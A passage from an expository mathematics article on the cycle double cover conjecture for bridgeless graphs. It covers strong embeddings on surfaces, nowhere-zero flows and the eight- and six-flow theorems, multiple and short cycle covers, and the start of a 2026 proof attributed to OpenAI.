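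The projective plane is *non-orientable*, meaning that a clockwise arrow can travel around the surface and come back anticlockwise. We therefore cannot direct the six cycles so that the two cycles through each edge run along it in opposite directions. On an *orientable* surface, such as the sphere or the torus, we can always direct the face boundaries of a strong embedding this way.

The Petersen graph also has a strong embedding on the torus, and a method of Ellingham and Zha leads from one embedding to the other. Take three of the six pentagons:

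- 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
- 2, 3, 3′, 0′, 2′
- 4, 0, 0′, 2′, 4′

Each two of them share one edge, and the three shared edges, 23, 40 and 0′2′, have no vertex in common. The pentagons form a ring that goes around the projective plane and cannot shrink to a point. Now let the two faces cross over at each shared edge. At the edge 23, for example, the outer pentagon ran 1, 2, 3, 4 and its neighbour ran 2′, 2, 3, 3′. After the change, one boundary runs 1, 2, 3, 3′ and the other runs 2′, 2, 3, 4. Doing this at all three edges turns the three pentagons into two cycles:

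- 2, 3, 4, 0, 0′, 2′
- 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3′, 0′, 2′, 4′

Together with the three remaining pentagons, they form the cover by five cycles that we built earlier around the pentagon and the star. The Euler characteristic is now 10 − 15 + 5 = 0, and one can check that the cycles can be given suitable directions, so the surface is a torus.

Ellingham and Zha prove that this works for any strong embedding on the projective plane that has such a ring of odd length. If the ring has an even number of faces, the crossings produce one closed walk that meets itself. For cubic graphs without an odd ring, they use reductions, including one for cycles of length four. They conclude that every 2-connected cubic graph that fits on the projective plane has a strong embedding on some orientable surface.

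### Results before 2026

Tutte's 1949 theorems on directed double covers were already about surfaces. In Zhang's restatement, a cubic graph has a three-edge-colouring exactly when it has a strong embedding on an orientable surface whose faces can be coloured with four colours so that the two sides of every edge have different colours. Three colours are enough exactly when the graph is bipartite. For example, K3,3 has such an embedding on the torus, with three faces of different colours.

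Later work found strong embeddings for graphs that fit on simple surfaces. Mohar cites papers by Xiaoya Zha on 2-connected graphs on the double torus (1995) and on non-orientable surfaces with up to five crosscaps (1997), where a *crosscap* is the non-orientable counterpart of a handle. Some highly symmetric graphs have embeddings with short faces. Ellingham and Zha list complete graphs, in which an edge joins every two vertices, among them. A complete graph has an orientable embedding in which every face is a triangle if its number of vertices leaves remainder 0, 3, 4 or 7 when divided by 12. For example, the complete graph with seven vertices has an embedding on the torus with 14 triangular faces. Ellingham and Zha add that mathematicians knew strong embeddings for few graphs in general.

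Mohar obtained a much wider range of surfaces for cubic graphs from Huck's theorem that a smallest counterexample to the cycle double cover conjecture has girth at least 12. The reductions behind this theorem can keep the graph on the same surface, so they also apply to a smallest counterexample on a given surface. Such a graph has n ≥ 126 vertices and 3n/2 edges. Each face has at least 12 edge sides, so there are at most n/4 faces, and the Euler characteristic is at most

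n − 3n/2 + n/4 = −n/4 ≤ −31.5.

A surface with g handles has Euler characteristic 2 − 2g, so a counterexample must have genus at least 17. Every bridgeless graph of genus at most 16 therefore has a double cover, and every connected cubic one has a strong embedding. The same calculation works for graphs drawn on surfaces with up to 33 crosscaps. It does not guarantee that the strong embedding is in an orientable surface.

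Other authors counted *singular* edges, which have the same face on both sides. Bender and Richmond showed in 1990 that a 3-edge-connected graph on a surface of Euler characteristic χ has at most 3 − 3χ singular edges, except on the projective plane, where it has at most one. This bound is weak for graphs that need many handles. In *Approximate cycle double cover*, Ghanbari and Šámal (2025) showed that every bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices has an embedding in which at most n/10 edges are singular. They first choose some cycles to be faces. An embedding with these faces always exists if no edge lies on more than two of the cycles and no two cycles use the same corner. An edge on a chosen cycle cannot be singular.

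Removing a perfect matching M₁ leaves a suitable list of cycles, so only the n/2 edges of M₁ can be singular. With a second perfect matching M₂, one can add the cycles formed by the edges in exactly one of M₁ and M₂. Only edges in both matchings can then be singular. By a theorem of Kaiser, Král' and Norine, the matchings can be chosen to share at most n/10 edges, which is one edge for the Petersen graph. Ghanbari and Šámal hoped for a bound that grows more slowly than n, and eight months later the proof of the conjecture lowered the bound to zero.

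Ghanbari and Šámal (2025), in *Facial diagrams and cycle double cover*, also tried to remove singular edges from a given embedding. They used *twists*, the same switches at single edges that Fischer tried. One twist repairs an edge that a face follows twice in the same direction, but not one that it follows in both directions. However, if two singular edges alternate along a face's boundary, at most two twists repair both. In an embedding with the fewest singular edges, a face therefore follows each singular edge once in each direction and no two of these edges alternate, so these repairs cannot remove them.

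### The surface behind the 2026 proof

The proof of July 2026 gives every bridgeless cubic graph a double cover, so every 2-connected cubic graph has a strong embedding. Oum notes that this settles the strong embedding conjecture for cubic graphs, but that the conjecture was still open for general graphs in August 2026. Jaeger's stronger conjecture, that every 2-connected graph has a strong embedding on an orientable surface, does not follow even for cubic graphs, because the construction does not guarantee that the surface is orientable. Neil Robertson and Zha conjectured that every graph with a non-orientable strong embedding also has an orientable one. For cubic graphs, this is now equivalent to Jaeger's conjecture.

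OpenAI wrote the proof in terms of linear equations, but Hušek and Šámal showed in July 2026 how to read the unknowns as an embedding. The unknowns are a three-bit vector for each vertex and a bit for each edge. Once we fix a cyclic order of the three edges at every vertex, the vector at a vertex determines a label for each of its three corners. The bit on an edge determines whether the two faces along it cross over in the middle or stay on their own sides, and therefore which corners at its two ends are connected. The equation for that edge holds exactly when connected corners have the same label. A solution is therefore an embedding with a three-bit label on each face. The labels on the two sides of an edge differ by the nonzero vector that the edge received at the start of the proof, so no face lies on both sides.

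## Flows and the eight-flow theorem

The vectors that the 2026 proof puts on the edges of a graph form a *nowhere-zero flow*. Tutte introduced such flows while studying map colouring and drawings on surfaces, and Kilpatrick and Jaeger proved that every bridgeless graph has one whose values are three-bit vectors. A short calculation also produces a three-bit flow from any double cover by at most eight even subgraphs, but getting a cover from a flow was difficult.

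### Labels that balance at every vertex

We give each edge a direction and a label from an *abelian group*, a set whose elements can be added and subtracted by the usual rules. Examples are the integers, the integers modulo k and the three-bit vectors. The labelling is a *flow* if, at every vertex, the labels on the incoming edges and those on the outgoing edges have the same sum. A flow is *nowhere-zero* if no label is zero. An integer flow is a *k-flow* if all its labels lie strictly between −k and k.

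The choice of directions does not matter, because reversing an edge and negating its label preserves the balance. Every bit vector is its own negative, so flows in bit vectors need no directions. The labels on the edges at each vertex only have to add up to zero.

A flow also balances across every cut. If we add up the conditions for all the vertices on one side, each edge within that side counts once as outgoing and once as incoming, so it cancels and only the edges of the cut remain. A bridge is a cut by itself, so its label must be zero, and a graph with a bridge therefore has no nowhere-zero flow.

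*Flows and cycles in graphs*, lecture notes by Šámal (2019), describes the link between flows and map colouring. If the faces of a planar drawing are coloured with elements of a group so that the two sides of every edge have different colours, each edge can be labelled with the colour on its left minus the colour on its right. These labels are nonzero, and going around a vertex adds and subtracts each colour equally often, so they form a nowhere-zero flow.

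Every nowhere-zero flow on a planar graph arises in this way. To recover the colours, give one face the colour zero and add or subtract an edge's label whenever you cross it. A small loop around a vertex returns to the same colour because the labels there balance, and any closed route in the plane is a combination of such loops, so a face's colour doesn't depend on the route taken to it.

### Three-edge-colourings are two-bit flows

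A three-edge-colouring of a cubic graph is the same as a labelling of its edges with 01, 10 and 11 that adds up to 00 at every vertex. The construction of snarks with large girth used this fact. Such a labelling is a nowhere-zero two-bit flow, so snarks, which have no three-edge-colouring, have no such flow.

A nowhere-zero two-bit flow on any graph divides the edges into three classes, labelled 01, 10 and 11. This is the same kind of division that Jaeger found for bridgeless graphs with no cut of three edges. The three unions of two classes therefore form a double cover. They consist of the edges whose first bit is 1, those whose second bit is 1 and those whose two bits differ. The same calculation with three bits gives seven even subgraphs, but they cover every edge four times instead of twice.

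### Only the size of the group matters

Groups of the same size can have different rules of addition. For example, adding 1 to itself gives 2 modulo 4, while adding any two-bit vector to itself gives 00. Tutte proved in 1954 that the number of nowhere-zero flows on a graph nevertheless depends only on the size of the group.

If two vertices u and v are joined by three parallel edges, all directed from u to v, the edges' labels a, b and c must add up to zero. In a group with n elements, there are n − 1 choices for a. The label b can be anything except 0 and −a, which leaves n − 2 choices, and a and b determine c. There are therefore (n − 1)(n − 2) nowhere-zero flows in any group of size n.

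For a general graph G, contract an edge e that is not a loop. Any nowhere-zero flow on the contracted graph extends to e in exactly one way, because the balance at one end of e determines its label. If that label is nonzero, the result is a nowhere-zero flow on G. If it is zero, deleting e leaves a nowhere-zero flow on the rest of G. Writing N for the number of nowhere-zero flows, G/e for the contracted graph and G − e for the graph without e, we get

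N(G) = N(G/e) − N(G − e).

A loop can have any nonzero label without affecting the balance, so deleting a loop divides the number of flows by n − 1. Repeating these steps leaves graphs with no edges, each of which has exactly one flow. The only property of the group used in the calculation is its order, n.

Tutte also proved that a graph has a nowhere-zero integer k-flow exactly when it has a nowhere-zero flow modulo k. Reducing the labels of an integer k-flow modulo k proves one direction. For the other, Šámal's proof starts by writing the labels of a nowhere-zero flow modulo k as integers from 1 to k − 1. The excess at each vertex, defined as the outgoing total minus the incoming total, is then a multiple of k but not necessarily zero.

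Suppose that a vertex a has positive excess, and consider the set of vertices reachable from a along directed paths. No edge leaves this set, so its total excess is at most zero, and it must contain a vertex b with negative excess. Subtracting k from every label on a directed path from a to b lowers the excess at a by k, raises it at b by k and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The new labels lie between −k and 0, and reversing the edges of the path makes their labels positive again. Repeating the procedure brings every excess to zero.

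For example, the three parallel edges from u to v, each labeled 1, form a flow modulo 3, but as integers the labels leave u with an excess of 3. Subtracting 3 from one label gives 1, 1 and −2, which is an integer 3-flow.

A graph therefore has a nowhere-zero 8-flow exactly when it has a nowhere-zero flow in three-bit vectors. By definition, a k-flow is also an m-flow for every m larger than k (a 6-flow is also an 8-flow, for example), so a graph with a nowhere-zero flow in one group has one in every larger group.

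### Three spanning trees give three bits

Tutte conjectured in 1954 that there is a fixed k for which every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero k-flow. Kilpatrick proved this with k = 8 in a 1975 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Tutte's First Colour-Cycle Conjecture*. Jaeger published an independent proof in 1976, and again in a longer paper in 1979. According to Oum, both obtained the main step from a theorem of Edmonds on matroids, and Jaeger published a simpler argument in 1988.

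The simpler argument uses *spanning trees*, which are connected subgraphs that contain every vertex but no cycle. Tutte and Nash-Williams proved in 1961 that a graph has t spanning trees, no two of which share an edge, exactly when every division of its vertices into m nonempty parts has at least t(m − 1) edges joining different parts. The condition is necessary because each tree needs at least m − 1 edges to connect the parts, but proving that it is sufficient is harder.

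Let G be a 3-edge-connected graph, and double every edge. Every cut of the doubled graph then has at least six edges, so if we divide its vertices into m ≥ 2 parts, at least six edges leave each part. Each of these edges joins two parts, so there are at least 6m/2 = 3m edges between parts, which is more than the 3(m − 1) that three trees require. The doubled graph therefore has three spanning trees, no two of which share an edge.

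We now merge the two copies of each edge. No tree contains both copies, because they form a cycle, so the three trees become spanning trees T₁, T₂ and T₃ of G. Each edge has only two copies, and each copy lies in at most one tree, so every edge of G is missing from at least one of the three trees.

Adding an edge outside T₁ to the tree creates exactly one cycle. Let F₁ be the set of edges that lie in an odd number of these cycles. F₁ is the symmetric difference of the cycles, so it is an even subgraph. Each edge outside T₁ lies only in its own cycle, so F₁ contains all of these edges. It may also contain some edges of the tree. Let F₂ and F₃ be the sets formed in the same way from T₂ and T₃.

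Finally, we label each edge with three bits, where the i-th bit is 1 if the edge lies in Fᵢ and 0 otherwise. The labels at every vertex add up to 000 modulo 2 because each Fᵢ is even. Each edge is missing from some tree Tᵢ and therefore lies in Fᵢ, so its label is not 000. The labels therefore form a nowhere-zero three-bit flow.

In K4, we can choose the three edges at vertex 1 as T₁, those at vertex 2 as T₂ and those at vertex 3 as T₃. Then F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the triangles 234, 134 and 124, which gives these labels:

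| Edge | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 |

At vertex 1, for example, 001 + 010 + 011 = 000.

The theorem extends to all bridgeless graphs by induction. If a connected bridgeless graph has a cut of two edges, contracting one of them gives a smaller graph, which has a nowhere-zero flow by the induction hypothesis. Giving the contracted edge the same label as the other edge of the cut extends this flow to the original graph.

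If every cut of G has at least four edges, doubling is unnecessary because G already has two spanning trees with no edge in common. The same construction then gives a nowhere-zero two-bit flow.

### Seymour's six-flow theorem

In 1981 Seymour improved the bound by proving that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero 6-flow. The remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3 determine such a flow modulo 6. The edges with odd labels form an even subgraph, and the remainders modulo 3 form a flow that is nonzero on all the other edges. The Petersen graph shows that 4 would not be enough, because it is a snark, and a snark has no nowhere-zero two-bit flow and so no nowhere-zero 4-flow. *Integer Flows on Cyclic Covers of Graphs* (October 2026) still lists Tutte's claim that 5 is enough as a conjecture.

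The 2026 proof does not need Seymour's 6-flow theorem, as OpenAI points out. It can start from any nowhere-zero three-bit flow, and the theorem of Kilpatrick and Jaeger provides one. A 6-flow is more restrictive, but the proof does not use the restriction. Its linear algebra requires labels made of bits, so a 6-flow would first have to be treated as an 8-flow and then replaced with a three-bit flow using Tutte's theorem. Kintali (2026) does this in *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I*, then converts the flow into a cover by the same kind of linear system.

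### From a double cover to a flow

If a graph has an 8-cycle double cover, we can name its even subgraphs with different three-bit vectors and label each edge with the sum of the names of the two subgraphs that contain it. The two names are different, so no label is 000. The labels at each vertex sum to 000, because each name occurs once for every edge of its subgraph there, and the number of those edges is even. The labels therefore form a nowhere-zero three-bit flow.

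In K4, giving the triangles 234, 134, 124 and 123 the names 100, 010, 001 and 000 produces exactly the flow we built from spanning trees. Edge 24, for example, lies in 234 and 124, so its label is 100 + 001 = 101.

The six 5-cycles that cover the Petersen graph also give a flow. Name the outer pentagon 000, and name the cycles that start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the earlier list 001, 010, 011, 100 and 101. The labels are then:

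| Edge | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outer edge from i to i+1 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
| spoke from i to i′ | 100 | 011 | 001 | 111 | 001 |
| inner edge from i′ to (i+2)′ | 110 | 101 | 111 | 010 | 110 |

The spoke at 0, for example, lies in the cycles that start at 4 and 0, so its label is 101 + 001 = 100. The other two edges at vertex 0 have labels 001 and 101, and the three labels add to 000. The names 110 and 111 are unused because the cover has only six even subgraphs.

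If the even subgraphs in a double cover can be directed so that the two through each edge run opposite ways, they can be named with ordinary numbers. Oum numbers the k directed subgraphs and labels each edge with the number of the subgraph that follows the edge's direction minus the number of the one that runs against it, modulo k. The two subgraphs have different numbers, and every subgraph enters and leaves each vertex equally often, so the labels form a nowhere-zero flow modulo k. The five faces of the Petersen graph on the torus can be directed this way, so the graph has a nowhere-zero 5-flow.

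### Why a flow does not immediately give a cover

A flow gives the sum of the two names on each edge, but not the names themselves. The label 011, for example, is the sum of four different pairs:

{000, 011}, {001, 010}, {100, 111}, {101, 110}.

To get a double cover, we must choose a pair of names for every edge so that each name occurs an even number of times at every vertex. A pair that works at one end of an edge may not fit the pairs at the other end.

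For a planar graph, the colours of the faces solve this problem by serving as the names. Adding up the labels along a route from face to face recovers these colours. On a torus, this method can fail because a route around the hole may return to its starting face with a different colour. For a graph without a given drawing, one would first have to find suitable faces, which for a cubic graph is the same as finding a double cover.

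Two-bit flows always give double covers. Hušek and Šámal trace the technique of turning flows into covers back to Tutte's 1949 paper, which links two-bit flows with covers by four even subgraphs. Kintali mentions later work by Zhang on 4-flows and covers with few even subgraphs, and by Xie and Zhang on pairs of integer flows that give double covers under additional conditions. Mathematicians had known for fifty years that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero three-bit flow, but until July 2026 nobody could turn an arbitrary one into a double cover.

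### DeVos's conjecture and Cayley graphs

A more general conjecture, posed by DeVos (2007) in the Open Problem Garden, would have supplied the missing step. He offered a bottle of wine for a solution. The conjecture starts from *tensions*. To form a tension, assign a group element to every vertex and label each edge with the difference between the elements at its ends. Planar duality exchanges flows and tensions, because the faces of a planar drawing are the vertices of the dual graph.

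Let M be a group and B a set of allowed labels that contains the negative of each of its elements. The *Cayley graph* Cay(M, B) has the elements of M as vertices and joins two of them if their difference lies in B. Let M′ and B′ be another such pair. A *homomorphism* from Cay(M, B) to Cay(M′, B′) is a map from M to M′ that sends every edge of the first graph to an edge of the second. Applying it to the vertex labels turns any tension with labels in B into one with labels in B′. DeVos conjectured that, similarly, whenever such a homomorphism exists, every graph with a flow in B also has a flow in B′. The conjecture holds for planar graphs by duality. It also holds when B and B′ contain all the nonzero elements of their groups, because a graph with a nowhere-zero flow in one group has one in any group at least as large.

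In *Homomorphisms of Cayley graphs and Cycle Double Covers*, Hušek and Šámal (2019) showed how the conjecture would produce double covers. Let M be a finite group, and let M′ consist of lists of integers with one position for each element of M. For each element a of M, let gₐ be the list with 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere. If a and b are different, gₐ − g_b has one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere. If a graph has a nowhere-zero flow in M, the conjecture implies that it also has a flow in M′ whose labels are all differences of this kind.

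This flow describes a directed double cover. The entries 1 and −1 in each position mark a directed even subgraph, and every edge lies in exactly two of these subgraphs, which traverse it in opposite directions. By Seymour's theorem, we can choose a group M with six elements, so DeVos's conjecture would give every bridgeless graph a directed double cover by at most six even subgraphs.

Hušek and Šámal also studied a stronger property, in which one converts a given flow edge by edge. For the map above, an edge with label x must receive two names that differ by x. They proved that this is always possible in groups with at most four elements. For cubic graphs, this recovers one direction of each of Tutte's 1949 theorems, on directed covers by three and by four even subgraphs. It can fail with five elements, as a computer search found a flow modulo 5 on K3,3 that does not come from any directed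 cover by five even subgraphs with suitable names. The choice of flow caused this failure, since K3,3 is bipartite and therefore has a directed double cover by three even subgraphs. Hušek and Šámal suggested that the property might always hold modulo k when k is the smallest number for which the graph has a nowhere-zero flow.

Arnold (2026) disproves DeVos's conjecture in *Counterexample to Flow-Transfer Conjectures*, using the Petersen graph. The paper chooses six even subgraphs whose symmetric differences produce all the others, and labels each edge with six bits that record which of the six contain it. Only these 15 labels are allowed in B. Arnold then applies the same kind of map, with bits instead of integers, and shows that the flow predicted by the conjecture would turn the cuts of the Petersen graph into the even subgraphs of another graph. By a theorem of Whitney, this is possible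 only if the Petersen graph is planar, which it is not.

The counterexample allows only 15 of the 63 nonzero six-bit labels. Hušek and Šámal's argument for double covers starts from a flow in which all nonzero labels are allowed, so the counterexample does not rule out the case they needed. The 2026 proof settles an undirected version of that case by finding suitable names for any nowhere-zero three-bit flow on a cubic graph.

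## Covering every edge four or six times

By 1992 the flow theorems had shown that every bridgeless graph has a list of cycles in which each edge occurs exactly four times, another in which each edge occurs exactly six times, and one for every larger even number. The remaining even case, in which each edge occurs exactly twice, is the cycle double cover conjecture. The four-times cover comes from a three-bit flow, which is also where the 2026 proof starts.

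### Seven even subgraphs

In the three-bit flow that Kilpatrick and Jaeger's theorem provides, the edges whose first bit is 1 form an even subgraph C₁, and the second and third bits give C₂ and C₃ in the same way. Their symmetric differences are four more even subgraphs:

C₁ △ C₂, C₁ △ C₃, C₂ △ C₃, C₁ △ C₂ △ C₃.

Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger proved in *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles* (1983) that every edge lies in exactly four of these seven combinations.

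An edge with the label 011 lies in C₂ and C₃ but not in C₁, so it also lies in C₁ △ C₂ and C₁ △ C₃. It does not lie in C₂ △ C₃, because it belongs to both C₂ and C₃. Nor does it lie in C₁ △ C₂ △ C₃, which contains only edges that lie in an odd number of C₁, C₂ and C₃. The edge is therefore covered four times.

Every edge lies in exactly four of the seven sets, whatever its label. Suppose an edge lies in C₁. With the empty set added to the list, the eight sets form four pairs that differ by C₁: the empty set and C₁; C₂ and C₁ △ C₂; C₃ and C₁ △ C₃; and C₂ △ C₃ and C₁ △ C₂ △ C₃. Exactly one set in each pair contains the edge. The same argument works for an edge in C₂ or C₃, and every edge lies in at least one of the three because no label is 000.

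For the flow on K4 that we built from spanning trees, C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the triangles 234, 134 and 124. The other four combinations are the triangle 123 and the three cycles of length four. The seven subgraphs are therefore the two double covers of K4 put together.

### Fan's theorem and the other even numbers

Genghua Fan proved in *Integer flows and cycle covers* (1992) that every bridgeless graph has ten even subgraphs that together use each edge exactly six times. The proof, which Chan gives in a short form, starts from Seymour's 6-flow theorem, which provides an even subgraph D and a flow f modulo 3 that is nonzero on every edge outside D. Split D into cycles, choose a direction for each, and let g be the flow that sends 1 around all of them. Then f, f + g and f + 2g are three flows modulo 3:

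- On an edge outside D, g is 0, so all three flows equal f and are nonzero.
- On an edge of D, g is 1 or −1, so the three flows take three different values modulo 3, and exactly one of them is zero.

The edges where a given flow is nonzero form a graph with a nowhere-zero flow modulo 3. Any such graph also has a nowhere-zero flow in two-bit vectors, which gives three even subgraphs that together use each edge twice. The three flows therefore produce nine even subgraphs. An edge outside D lies in 3 × 2 = 6 of them, and an edge of D lies in 2 × 2 = 4.

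Replacing each of the nine subgraphs with its symmetric difference with D, then adding D as a tenth subgraph, corrects the count on D. Neither step affects edges outside D. After the replacement, each edge of D lies in the five subgraphs that did not contain it before, and adding D brings its count to six.

Nine even subgraphs are not always enough to cover every edge six times, and the Petersen graph is again the counterexample. In such a cover of a cubic graph, the three edges at each vertex would be used 18 times in total. Each subgraph uses at most two of them, so all nine would have to use exactly two edges at every vertex. The edges that a subgraph misses would then form a perfect matching, and each edge would lie in three of the nine matchings. The Petersen graph has exactly six perfect matchings, and any two share exactly one edge, which lies in no other perfect matching. If the i-th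 matching appeared xᵢ times among the nine, then xᵢ + xⱼ would equal 3 for every pair i ≠ j. All six numbers would have to be 3/2, which is impossible because they must be whole numbers.

The six matchings give a 4-cover of the Petersen graph by six even subgraphs, one fewer than Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger need in general. The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture states that six are enough for every bridgeless cubic graph. In *On some perfect matching conjectures in infinite, cubic, bridgeless graphs*, Magalhães Júnior and Silva (2026) describe it as open since 1971.

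Every even number from 4 upward is a sum of 4s and 6s, so combining copies of the two covers gives every even multiplicity except 2. By Chan's count, using every edge 2k times this way requires 3k + ⌈k/3⌉ subgraphs. For k = 1 the formula would give four, which is too few for any snark.

Odd multiplicities are much simpler. If d edges meet at a vertex and each is covered k times, the cut formed by those edges has total weight kd, which must be even. An odd k is therefore possible only if every vertex has even degree, and then listing the whole graph k times gives a cover. According to *Signed circuit 6-covers of signed K_4-minor-free graphs* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the only case left was k = 2.

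The gap is wider for directed covers, in which the cycles must use each edge equally often in both directions. Taking every subgraph of the 4-cover once in each direction gives a directed cover with multiplicity 8. DeVos and Goddyn adapted Fan's argument to get multiplicity 6 with eleven directed even subgraphs. Combining these covers gives every positive even multiplicity except 2, 4 and 10, which DeVos listed as open in the Open Problem Garden.

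### Why the seven subgraphs do not give a double cover

The four triangles of K₄ are C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₁ △ C₂ △ C₃, and they form a double cover. This raises the question of whether the same selection, or another fixed selection from the seven combinations, gives a double cover of every graph.

Counting labels shows that this is impossible. Each combination contains the edges with exactly four of the seven nonzero labels. C₁, for example, contains those with the labels 100, 101, 110 and 111. If we select k combinations, with repeats allowed, they cover the labels 4k times in total. Covering each of the seven labels twice would require 4k = 14, but 14 is not a multiple of 4. Giving each of the seven combinations a weight of one half would cover every label twice, but a double cover must use whole cycles.

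The argument assumes that all seven labels occur in the flow. Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Signed cycle double covers*, show how close a fixed selection can come to a double cover. The four combinations that contain a given label cover each edge with that label four times and every other edge twice. For the label 111, these combinations gave the triangles in K4. They form a double cover there because no edge has the label 111 in that flow.

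If any label is missing from a flow, the same selection gives a double cover by four even subgraphs. A snark has no such cover, so every nowhere-zero three-bit flow on a snark uses all seven labels. For example, the earlier flow on the Petersen graph has the label 001 on three edges and each of the other six labels on two. Four of the seven combinations contain the label 001 and have nine edges, while the other three have eight. All seven are single cycles, because two disjoint cycles in the Petersen graph need at least ten edges. Their lengths add up to 4 × 9 + 3 × 8 = 60, the correct total for a 4-cover. The lengths in a double cover must add up to 30, which is impossible using only eights and nines, so no selection of these cycles is a double cover.

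That flow came from a double cover by six pentagons, but none of the pentagons is among the seven combinations. The pentagons named 100 and 101 share one edge, and their symmetric difference is C₁, a cycle of length eight. We cannot recover the pentagons by taking symmetric differences of the combinations, because the symmetric difference of any two combinations is another of the seven.

Recovering the pentagons requires treating edges with the same label differently. The spokes at 2 and 4 both have the label 001, but the spoke at 2 lies in the pentagons named 010 and 011, and the spoke at 4 lies in those named 100 and 101. No selection from the seven combinations can distinguish these two edges. OpenAI's proof can, because it involves choosing an additional vector at each vertex. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom traces the core ideas of that proof to the 1983 paper,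 which OpenAI does not cite.

### Short covers

The 1983 paper was about short covers. A *cycle cover* is a list of cycles that uses every edge at least once, and its *length* is the total length of its cycles. A double cover of a graph with m edges has length 2m, and one can ask how much shorter a cycle cover can be.

In a cubic graph with n vertices and m edges, any collection of cycles that covers every edge has total length at least 4m/3. The cycles use each of the three edges at a vertex at least once, and the total number of uses there is even, so it is at least four. Summing over all vertices gives at least 4n and counts every use twice, so the total length is at least 2n, which equals 4m/3. A graph with a three-edge-colouring attains this bound, because the edges of any two colours form cycles of total length 2m/3, and two different pairs of colours cover every edge.

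Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and independently Noga Alon and Michael Tarsi, proved that every bridgeless graph has a cycle cover of length at most 5m/3. Shi and Zhang derive this bound from the four combinations that almost form a double cover. They use the 1983 paper's observation that one can choose the flow so that C₁ contains at least two thirds of the edges.

In a 3-edge-connected cubic graph, C₁ can consist of the cycles that remain after removing a suitable perfect matching M. By a theorem of Edmonds, the graph has a list of perfect matchings such that each edge is in exactly one third of them. On average, these matchings use one edge of each three-edge cut. Each side of such a cut has an odd number of vertices, so every matching uses at least one edge of the cut. Since the average is one, every matching in the list uses exactly one. If M is any of these matchings, shrinking each remaining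 cycle to a vertex gives a graph in which every cut has at least four edges, and this graph therefore has a nowhere-zero two-bit flow. The flow's labels extend around the shrunken cycles, and adding a first bit that is 1 on the cycles and 0 on M gives the three-bit flow.

At most m/3 edges lie outside C₁, and they share the labels 001, 010 and 011. One of these labels therefore occurs on at most m/9 edges. The four combinations that contain this label have total length at most

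2m + 2m/9 = 20m/9.

Every edge lies in at least two of the four, so we can leave out the longest and still cover the graph. This removes at least a quarter of the total length and leaves at most 5m/3.

### The 7/5 conjecture

According to *Short cycle covers of cubic graphs and intersecting 5-circuits* (2019), Alon and Tarsi, and independently Jaeger, conjectured that every bridgeless graph has a cycle cover of length at most 7m/5. The Petersen graph shows that no smaller fraction would do. It has 15 edges, so the conjecture allows length 21. *Cubic graphs of colouring defect 3 and conjectures of Berge and Alon-Tarsi* (2025) describes a cover of exactly this length, made of three pentagons through one vertex and a hexagon through the six vertices at distance two from it. With vertex 0 as the common vertex, the cycles are:

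- 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
- 0, 1, 1′, 3′, 0′
- 0, 4, 4′, 2′, 0′
- 2, 3, 3′, 1′, 4′, 2′

A cover of length 20 would use the three edges at each vertex four times in total, so one edge would occur twice and the other two once. The edges that occur twice would form a perfect matching, and removing any perfect matching from the Petersen graph leaves two 5-cycles. The cover would therefore be a faithful cover with weight 2 on the matching and weight 1 on the 5-cycles, but we have already seen that no such cover exists.

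Jamshy and Tarsi (1992), in *Short cycle covers and the cycle double cover conjecture*, proved that the 7/5 conjecture implies the cycle double cover conjecture. A construction that Shi and Zhang take from Jamshy and Tarsi shows why. Let G be a bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices. The construction replaces every vertex of G with a copy of the Petersen graph missing one vertex, as in the graphs of large oddness, but joins the loose ends of neighbouring copies at a new vertex of degree two. Each copy keeps all 15 edges, so the new graph has 15n edges.

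If the 7/5 conjecture holds, the new graph has a cycle cover of length at most 21n. Inside each copy, joining the three loose ends at the missing vertex turns the cover into a cover of the Petersen graph, and any such cover has length at least 21. Since there are n copies, the length in each must be exactly 21.

A cover of the Petersen graph with length 21 uses each edge at most twice. Each use of an edge counts at both of its ends, so the counts at the ten vertices total 42. Each count is even and at least four, so one vertex has six uses and the other nine have four. If an edge were used three times, both its ends would have at least five uses and therefore at least six, but only one vertex has that many.

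Shrinking each copy back to a single vertex turns the cover into a list of even subgraphs of G that together use every edge once or twice. G then has a double cover by the argument for Itai and Rodeh's version of the conjecture.

The reverse implication does not hold, so the 2026 proof does not settle the 7/5 conjecture. The proof gives eight even subgraphs with total length 2m, and leaving out the largest reduces this to at most 7m/4, which is more than 5m/3. A double cover by five even subgraphs would give at most 8m/5 in the same way.

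In *Bound on shortest cycle covers*, Song and Zhu (2024) lowered the general bound, which had stood at 5m/3 for 40 years, to 5m/3 − (log₂ m)/42. They construct two covers from a large even subgraph like C₁. As that subgraph splits into more cycles, their bound for the first cover improves and their bound for the second gets worse, so one of the two covers is always short enough. If at least three edges meet at every vertex, the bound drops to about 1.611m. Vertices of degree two weaken the bound because they can make some edges of the underlying graph count many times over. For cubic graphs, *Short cycle covers of cubic graphs and intersecting 5-circuits* proves a bound of 212m/135, or about 1.570m.

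The 7/5 conjecture still appears to be open, although the shortest covers of the known snarks stay well below its bound as the snarks get larger. Brinkmann and colleagues found that every snark on their list has a cover of length 4m/3, except the Petersen graph and one other, which need length 4m/3 + 1. They conjectured that the excess over 4m/3 always grows more slowly than m. *Cubic graphs of colouring defect 3 and conjectures of Berge and Alon-Tarsi* proves that an excess of one is enough for every snark with three perfect matchings that together miss only three edges.

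## The July 2026 proof, step by step

Like the construction of the cover by seven even subgraphs, OpenAI's proof starts from a three-bit flow, but it puts two vectors on every edge. Suitable pairs are easy to find around a single vertex. To make them agree at the two ends of every edge, the proof sets up a system of linear equations in bits and shows that it always has a solution.

### The starting point

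It is enough to find a double cover of every bridgeless cubic graph, by the reduction to cubic graphs. Let G be such a graph. It has no loops, because the only other edge at a vertex with a loop would be a bridge. G has a nowhere-zero three-bit flow f, by the theorem of Kilpatrick and Jaeger. From here on, f(e) is the label of the edge e, and 0 also stands for the vector 000.

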